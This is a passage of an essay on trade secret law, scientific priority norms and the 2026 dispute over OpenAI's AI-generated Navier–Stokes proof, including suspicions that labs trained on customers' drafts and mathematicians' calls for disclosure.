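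Prosecutors also say that Alfozan looked up OpenAI's meetings with Saudi officials and exchanged messages with a representative of the Saudi royal family about joining an AI project there. His lawyers point out that he has lived in the United States for 15 years and was applying for citizenship. The court kept him in custody although Saudi Arabia offered to guarantee $1 million in bail, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*.

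He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to the Chinese news site ifeng, which cites the Wall Street Journal, and was due back in court on 17 November. No court has decided whether he planted the device or whom he meant it to benefit. A competitor that received recordings made this way would be liable for using any secrets in them once it had reason to know their source.

### How the law changes incentives

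European lawmakers justified the Trade Secrets Directive partly as a way to protect "first-mover returns", the profits from being early. They argued that companies invest less when competitors can steal the results, which is Arrow's worry about appropriability. They gave owners no exclusive right to the knowledge, so that others could still discover it.

Stronger trade secret protection makes secrecy more profitable compared with publishing or patenting. In Kim and Poggi's model, for example, firms hide discoveries when they have little to fear from a rival's later patent. A lab that can recover its losses in court can also spend less on guarding its secrets. Suppose a secret is worth $100 million and has a 20% chance of leaking, and that $10 million of extra security would cut the chance to 5%. Without legal protection, the security saves $15 million on average, which is more than it costs.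 If courts would restore half of any loss, it saves only $7.5 million, so it is no longer worth buying. The lab still has to take reasonable steps to guard a secret, or it loses the legal protection too.

Where trade secret protection is weak, labs have more reason to divide knowledge among employees, as OpenAI reportedly did, and to sell products before their secrets get out. According to the directive's preamble, companies in countries with weaker laws spend more on protective measures.

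Even a strong law protects AI labs less than it appears to, because courts are slow. More than eight months passed between OpenAI's answer to xAI and the final dismissal. If the monthly value of a secret halves every two months, as in the earlier example about delayed publication, only about 6% of that value is left after eight months. An order to stop using the secret would then achieve little, so the owner would depend on damages.

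American courts can award the owner's losses and the defendant's gains, and can add up to twice that amount if the defendant acted willfully and maliciously. Suppose a lab gains $60 million from a stolen method and would have to pay $180 million if it lost in court. Using the method is profitable on average if the chance of losing is below one in three. The chance could easily be lower, because it is hard to prove what went into a model. Criminal penalties add to the deterrent. An organisation convicted of theft can face a fine of three times the secret's value, which includes the research costs it avoided.

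The law also gives careful labs a reason to avoid some knowledge. A lab close to a discovery may refuse to hear a tip about it, because the tip would make its own work look stolen. It may tell new hires not to bring files from their old employer, and may temporarily keep them off the project most like their previous one. These precautions slow the flow of methods between labs.

It is uncertain whether stronger trade secret protection would help in a dangerous race. It makes being first more valuable, which drives most of the hurry in Gan's model. It could also make a leader's head start more secure, which in Bostrom's view might leave time for safety work.

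## The Navier–Stokes dispute and the norms of scientific credit

Trade secret law gives little protection to a mathematician who has told colleagues about a promising idea. The mathematician may still expect credit, because scientists have their own customs about using one another's ideas. In September 2026, OpenAI had a dispute with two mathematicians over these customs after its AI agents solved a famous problem the two had been working toward solving.

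### What each side solved

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether the equations allow a smoothly moving fluid to "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer to any of four versions of the question. Versions A and B ask for a proof that a fluid with no outside force on it always stays smooth. Versions C and D ask for an example of a breakdown and allow a smooth outside force.

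Two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed an unusual way to look for a breakdown. They combine an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution, into a solution that blows up, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). But the force they needed was too rough to meet the Clay Institute's conditions.

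Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, spent most of a year trying to make the force smooth, working with Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. In August they succeeded for the Euler equations and two related systems. On the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao called this a breakthrough that did not quite reach Navier–Stokes (*Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*).

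| Date in 2026 | Event | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge find a blowup in the Euler equations with a smooth force | Buckmaster |
| 22 August | They finish a computer check of the proof in Lean | Buckmaster |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new internal model | OpenAI |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears a rumour that two Millennium Prize problems have fallen and sets its agents to work on all the open ones | OpenAI |
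| 3 September | Buckmaster emails a mathematician at OpenAI | Buckmaster |
| 5 September | The agents produce a Navier–Stokes proof, 88 hours after the launch | OpenAI |
| 6 September | OpenAI finishes its Lean check, and its researchers speak to Buckmaster twice | Both sides |
| 7 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge release their results, with a statement by Buckmaster about OpenAI | Public |
| 8 September | OpenAI releases its proof, about 12 hours later | Public |
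| 20 November | Buckmaster and Alpöge release a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force | Public |

OpenAI's September proof uses a smooth force and settles versions C and D. The November proof, which Tao described that month in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*, is stronger because no outside force helps cause the breakdown. OpenAI had published an unforced blowup for the simpler Euler equations in September.

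The dispute concerns events in the first week of September. Buckmaster complained that OpenAI started working because it had heard of his work, that it may have learned his approach, that it may have trained its model on his drafts, and that it tried to keep Alpöge from getting credit.

### Acting on a rumour

Buckmaster says OpenAI for some time avoided telling him when it had sent its first prompt, then agreed that it had sent it after news of his work arrived. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) attributes the effort to the rumour of 1 September and the strength of its new model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was "curious if ours could do it too". Both sides therefore agree that the rumour set off the race.

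The rumour was wrong in an important way, because nobody had solved a Millennium Prize problem, but it could still be useful to OpenAI. As in the earlier example, a lab can have good reason to act on a rumour that is quite likely to be false.

How the rumour reached OpenAI is still unclear. Altman says it was on the internet. In *A Modest Proposal*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit (2026) writes that the earliest online mention he found was from 4 September, three days after OpenAI started. He also found a description from 5 September that traced the rumour to private messages. Woit had heard that Alpöge told colleagues at Anthropic about the work and that the news got to OpenAI, possibly with some information about the methods. That is also a rumour, but it resembles Buckmaster's statement that Alpöge had received tips about a leak to OpenAI.

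The source of the rumours matters because the law treats a public rumour very differently from a private tip by someone who owed a duty of secrecy. Neither side has published a dated message or post showing what OpenAI's researchers had read by 1 September. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* describes the rumours as vague, which fits OpenAI's account better than a detailed leak would.

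OpenAI might have tried the problem even without the rumour. Woit thinks AI companies probably test new models on the Millennium problems regularly, but with limited resources. If so, the rumour may mainly have affected how much OpenAI was willing to spend. Its agents wrote about 300 billion tokens (short chunks of text) across all the problems, which Willison (2026) calculated would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. About 130 billion of those tokens, or $6.5 million worth, went on Navier–Stokes.

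### Learning the approach

Buckmaster wrote that hearing the word "forced" on the call was "a bright red flag". He knew of almost nobody else working on a smooth outside force, and he did not think a model would arrive at it in a few days from the problem statement alone. According to Scientific American, he alleges that OpenAI focused on forcing only after hearing about his work.

OpenAI says it gave all four versions of the problem to separate groups of agents. Versions C and D mention the force, so anyone who reads the official problem can choose that route without a tip. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Sébastien Bubeck, who led the OpenAI effort, says the team saw none of the pair's work before its release and that nobody on the team knew enough about fluid dynamics to contribute to the mathematics.

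Choosing the forced version is only part of the approach, which also requires constructing the blowup. According to Scientific American, Bubeck told reporters that OpenAI's Euler proof used completely different means from the pair's, but its Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method. In its written account, OpenAI says only that the proofs "differ significantly".

The similarity between the two sides' methods is weak evidence of a leak. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published their technique, and Quanta Magazine reports that both sides relied heavily on their work. OpenAI's agents could search a stored copy of the internet, and two teams that read the same papers may well build similar proofs.

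OpenAI could clarify whether Buckmaster's email influenced its decision to move agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. OpenAI says it moved them because its agents had solved the unforced Euler problem. That took about 50 hours, so if those agents started with the others on 1 September, they finished on 3 September or very early on the 4th. The email arrived on 3 September. As Buckmaster quotes it, the email names neither the problem nor the method, so OpenAI could not have learned much about either from it.

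Dated prompts would help settle this. If OpenAI gave versions C and D to its agents on the first day, Buckmaster's email did not influence the choice, although an earlier tip might have. OpenAI says that during its discussions with the pair, it offered to show them all of its prompts.

The two sides also disagreed about how much people had helped the agents. In his first text message to Alpöge, Bubeck said the model had needed "very little human input". Buckmaster says he learned on the call that a whole team had been involved. OpenAI's published account partly supports him. Its staff chose the problems, moved agents between them, gave the agents the Euler solution and used Codex to pass useful ideas from one group to another. This took a lot of management, but not necessarily any mathematical advice.

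### Customers' drafts and the training of models

Buckmaster and Alpöge put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges* that they used Claude and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for the mathematics, and Astra only to check and write up the results. Buckmaster says he asked whether OpenAI's new model had been trained on these sessions or had access to them. OpenAI's researchers told him the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and got no answer.

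Two days later OpenAI wrote that nobody had accessed the pair's data to solve the problem. It added that "de-identified data" from their use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. De-identifying data removes whatever connects it to a particular person but leaves the mathematics intact, so an idea for a proof could survive.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, denied that anyone there had read the pair's prompts, according to TNW. He added that the model worked on high-security computers without live web access. The lack of web access would have kept the agents from looking up the drafts while they worked, but it would not have affected what the model had learned in training.

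Whether OpenAI was allowed to train on the drafts depends on the product and the contract. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* notes that it is unclear whether Buckmaster used Codex as an individual or under an enterprise agreement. He paid for his group's tools out of his research funds, which does not settle the question.

The suspicion is fairly easy to test. The pair could give OpenAI their drafts, and an independent examiner could search the training data for passages from them. If the examiner found none, the suspicion would be hard to maintain. If the examiner found some, it would still be unclear whether the model had needed them, because the Madrid pair's published papers contain the basic idea.

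Buckmaster wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used his data and that he was not accusing anyone. He has called for an independent investigation.

### The offer of credit

Bubeck's first message said that all the academic accolades for the Navier–Stokes result should go to Alpöge and Buckmaster, and offered to share everything, including the prompts. He has confirmed a screenshot of the message. At the time, OpenAI believed that the pair had also solved Navier–Stokes. It learned on 6 September that they had solved the forced Euler problem instead.

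Buckmaster says OpenAI then made him two offers. Under the first, the pair could post their Euler result and OpenAI would post its Navier–Stokes result the next day. Under the second, once the Euler result was out, Buckmaster alone could write the Navier–Stokes paper and acknowledge that an OpenAI model had solved the problem. He says Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge to be removed as an author. Buckmaster declined both offers and said he would go public if OpenAI released its result as proposed. According to Buckmaster, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?"

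Bubeck denies that he ever asked to remove Alpöge's name from Alpöge's own work. He says he was discussing who should rewrite OpenAI's proof when he remarked that things would be simpler if Alpöge did not work for Anthropic. He thought it inappropriate for a competitor's employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. He also wanted to let the pair use OpenAI's internal model to get from Euler to Navier–Stokes themselves, and did not know how to do that with someone from Anthropic. He apologised for the remark about Buckmaster's career and says he retracted it immediately.

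The two accounts agree that Bubeck objected to having an Anthropic employee as an author, and that Buckmaster's second offer concerned a paper on OpenAI's proof. They differ on whether Bubeck also meant the pair's own papers and whether the career remark was a threat. Altman backed Bubeck, but he was relying on conversations with his staff. Alpöge was not on the calls, and nobody has published a recording.

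Alpöge's position was also unclear. Buckmaster describes his work with Alpöge as a personal collaboration without any agreement with either employer. Bubeck says that the pair admitted using Anthropic's internal models for the Euler proof, and that he therefore could not treat Alpöge as an independent academic. Alpöge could well have been working in his own time while having access to tools that no outside mathematician had.

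Neither side's negotiations fit the usual rules of authorship very well. Scientists expect authors to have contributed to the work. Buckmaster had not contributed to OpenAI's proof, so under those rules he had no claim to write it up as its author. Under the same rules, Alpöge's employer was irrelevant to his right to be named on the Euler paper. OpenAI has since recognised the pair's priority on forced Euler and says it does not intend to claim the Millennium Prize.

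Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that the heroes of the story were Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster says Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize for mathematicians under 40. One commenter on Woit's post thought Buckmaster should have tried to work with Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa instead of using AI to get ahead of them. Martínez-Zoroa said he would have liked to finish the problem himself but was very happy for Buckmaster.

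### Priority, and sprinting past someone who is close

The sociologist Robert Merton explained in *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957) why scientists fight so hard over credit. Science expects its members to give their findings away, so about all they can keep is recognition for having been first. This makes priority close to a property right, and Merton thought this was why even modest people and their friends argue bitterly about it.

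The custom allows for ties. In 1858 Charles Darwin received an essay by Alfred Russel Wallace setting out the theory of natural selection, which Darwin had worked on for about twenty years without publishing. Darwin's friends arranged to have both men's work read at the same meeting. OpenAI's offer of a joint announcement is similar, but Darwin had not started his work in response to news of Wallace's.

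The priority rule rewards whoever is first, so it does not forbid hurrying. But according to the newsletter Understanding AI, mathematicians consider it bad form to learn that a colleague has promising early results and then rush to finish first. If everyone did this, mathematicians would have to hide their work until it was ready to publish.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the custom protects openness. Suppose a mathematician with a good idea has a 30% chance of finishing the proof alone and a 50% chance after discussing it with colleagues. If somebody hears of the idea and finishes first, the mathematician gets nothing, which is a harsher loss than Hill and Stein measured in structural biology. Talking is worthwhile as long as the chance of being overtaken is below 40%. Until recently, that risk was usually small because overtaking a colleague took an expert months of hard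 work, whereas OpenAI needed money and four days.

Peter Shor, a mathematician known for his work on quantum computing, wrote in a comment on Woit's post that such disputes are older than AI. He knew of someone who mentioned a problem and a general approach to a researcher at another university, who soon posted a paper with a similar result. There was little anyone could do about it. Shor thought the publicity around the Navier–Stokes dispute might eventually reveal what had happened in that case.

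### The case for racing

OpenAI has a good defence. The Clay Institute published the problem in 2000 so that people would try to solve it, and nobody can reserve it. If a rumour of success obliged everyone else to stop, anyone could make rivals stop by starting one. In this case, the others would have stopped work because of a solution that did not exist.

Competition also produced the result quickly, though it is hard to say how much time it saved. Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own, stronger proof about ten weeks after OpenAI's, so the race may have brought the answer forward by ten weeks or less. But they could read OpenAI's proof in the meantime, and they might have taken longer without it.

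Buckmaster and Alpöge had planned to spend weeks making their AI-generated proofs readable, but they rushed to publish instead, and Buckmaster apologised that the Euler paper "can only be described as AI slop". Hill and Stein found that biologists also do worse work when they race.

Understanding AI accepts that some of OpenAI's behaviour might have been reasonable against a rich competitor such as Anthropic, but not against an academic. Bubeck says he thought the competitor was Anthropic, partly because of what Alpöge had posted online. He also says Alpöge had contacted an OpenAI employee unprompted that Wednesday. This defence is strongest for the first two days. In his email of 3 September, Buckmaster told an OpenAI mathematician that the work was not an institutional effort and that he paid for his own tools. The agents finished on 5 September, so OpenAI had time to stop or slow down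 if the message reached the people in charge.

According to Buckmaster, the mathematician replied the same day, offering computing power and asking for details so that they could avoid competing. Buckmaster put off a conversation until the following week. He had reason to be wary, but OpenAI could fairly say that it tried to coordinate before it had a proof.

### Two similar complaints

Other researchers have since suspected that a lab's model benefited from what they had typed into it.

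The ten results by Astra that OpenAI announced in August included the first known non-sofic group. A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube, and it is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can approximate it as closely as one likes. Andreas Thom, a mathematician in Dresden, had spent months discussing related questions with ChatGPT. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that he was surprised Astra took the same route as he and his co-author Gabor Kun had, since most researchers preferred another.

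Thom wrote to Bubeck and another OpenAI researcher, Mark Sellke, asking whether his chats had entered the training data and whether the system could access them while it worked. Sellke answered in one line that this did not happen. When OpenAI published its caveat about de-identified data in September, Thom concluded that the answer had covered only direct access and called it dishonest in hindsight. He had switched off training on his chats on 29 June, but the setting does not cover earlier chats.

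Thom does not claim to have proof. He asked OpenAI to explain the basis for its denial, but it had not publicly responded by 10 September. As with Navier–Stokes, the model could have found the approach in published work. But if OpenAI cannot trace de-identified data, as its September statement suggests, it is hard to see how Sellke could have been so sure.

The other complaint is about Anthropic. On 23 September, the company's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA, and they come from viruses that infect bacteria. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had identified the same sequences in 2022 and named them "jumbotrons". The team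 had not published the result.

Rodríguez Mestre had given Claude access to his thesis, the laboratory's shared folders and his emails with collaborators. He told elDiarioAR (*Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*) that he had no proof Claude had used them. He thought Anthropic might have used his data, but found it more likely that its scientists already knew about the sequences and steered the model towards them. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) also covered his complaint.

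Anthropic's account is hard to reconcile with either explanation. The company says its biologists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting new reverse transcriptases. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a team of 950 agents searched for 21 hours and narrowed 3,500 candidates down to 20, and one agent noticed an odd repeating pattern beside one of the genes.

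Independent discovery seems at least as likely as a leak. Rodríguez Mestre's team had found the sequences four years earlier with much weaker tools, so a large search for strange reverse transcriptases could easily find them again. If Anthropic did find them independently, its mistake was presenting as new something another group already knew, which is easy to do when that group has not published. By custom, Anthropic would then get credit for publishing first, but it should acknowledge the earlier work now that it knows about it.

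In all three disputes, the researchers cannot show that a model used their material, and the lab cannot easily show that it didn't. Axios asked whether labs now compete with their own customers. In these cases they did, at least in the sense that a lab announced a result in an area where customers were using its product for the same research.

### Reasons to keep quiet

Tao warned after OpenAI's announcement that even a rumour of someone's progress can now set off a huge AI effort to finish the problem first. Live Science reports that he feared researchers would stop sharing promising directions, doing lasting damage to mathematics. According to eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026), he had already published a thread on 3 September, before anyone outside OpenAI knew of its proof, about how a company could technically solve Navier–Stokes in private and add almost nothing to mathematics.

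Willison, a programmer and blogger, compared the situation with computer security, where a rumour of an unpatched flaw in a program is now often enough for someone to find it using AI agents. The comparison is apt because in both cases a rumour shows that a search is likely to succeed. But a software company can end the danger by fixing the flaw, while mathematicians can protect themselves only by finishing quickly or saying nothing.

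Rumours are not necessary if mathematicians have written down the problems they want to solve. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, argues that a list of open problems has become "a bullseye painted on your field". Such lists used to give graduate students and young researchers problems to work on. The title refers to a science fiction idea in which civilisations stay silent because anyone who reveals their position gets attacked.

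Anderson, a professor at Ohio State University, tested this on his own subject. He asked Claude to choose three promising problems from a published list in algebraic combinatorics, then had Claude and Astra work on them. He put no mathematics in his prompts and mostly told the models to keep going. The models produced solutions to two of the problems in a couple of hours and struggled with the third. Anderson had not checked the two solutions, so the experiment shows how little effort an attempt now takes more clearly than how often one succeeds.

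Some scientists have already changed how they work. Rodríguez Mestre said he would stop using Claude and move to open-source models. César de la Fuente, who uses AI to look for new medicines at the University of Pennsylvania, told elDiarioAR that his laboratory keeps its results out of commercial AI systems and works on its own computers. These practices protect scientists' ideas from the AI labs but mean using weaker models. The AI labs also lose customers.

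Mathematicians who hide their steps also give up the gains from sharing that Banerjee and colleagues calculated, just when their competitors have thousands of agents that share everything with one another.

### What mathematicians have asked for

On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving them is a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks. They asked for transparency and warned that mathematicians who distrust the companies will stop sharing results, according to elDiarioAR.

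Woit had proposed a more specific remedy two days earlier. Physicists and biologists have to describe how they did an experiment, and he wanted anyone who gets a proof from AI agents to likewise report which agents, training data and prompts were used, and when. This would help other mathematicians use the methods and help settle arguments about priority.

Several people objected in the comments. One pointed out that nobody asks human mathematicians to explain how an idea came to them, and that a computer-checked proof is already easier to verify than most papers. The objection is fair if the aim is to check whether a theorem is true, but not if the aim is to assign credit, which depends on where the idea came from. Another commenter thought the labs would ignore such a demand because mathematicians bring them very little money.

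On 29 September an outside group of mathematicians who advise OpenAI published detailed recommendations, AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), after more than 600 people answered its survey. It opens by asking labs to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. For labs that continue, it recommends that they:

- document how they came to use AI on each problem they solve
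- publish the prompts, the model's name, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost
- search the literature and cite whoever had the ideas first, even if the model found them independently
- when they release many results at once, report how many problems of similar difficulty the models failed to solve, and how they chose the problems
- help to pay for the work of understanding the proofs, without directing it.

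The first of these would have changed the Navier–Stokes announcement least, since OpenAI admitted that a rumour had started the effort. A stricter version, requiring the lab to say who heard what and when, would have answered more of Buckmaster's questions. The recommendation to cite earlier ideas would have helped Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, regardless of what OpenAI's agents had read.

Reporting failures would be a bigger change. OpenAI tried every open Millennium problem in September, and a list of the failures would show other researchers which problems AI has not yet solved. It might also help a competitor decide which problem to spend $15 million on next.

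The recommendations are voluntary. In the following months, OpenAI released its Yang–Mills proof in stages, which went against the group's principle that labs should release significant results as soon as possible.
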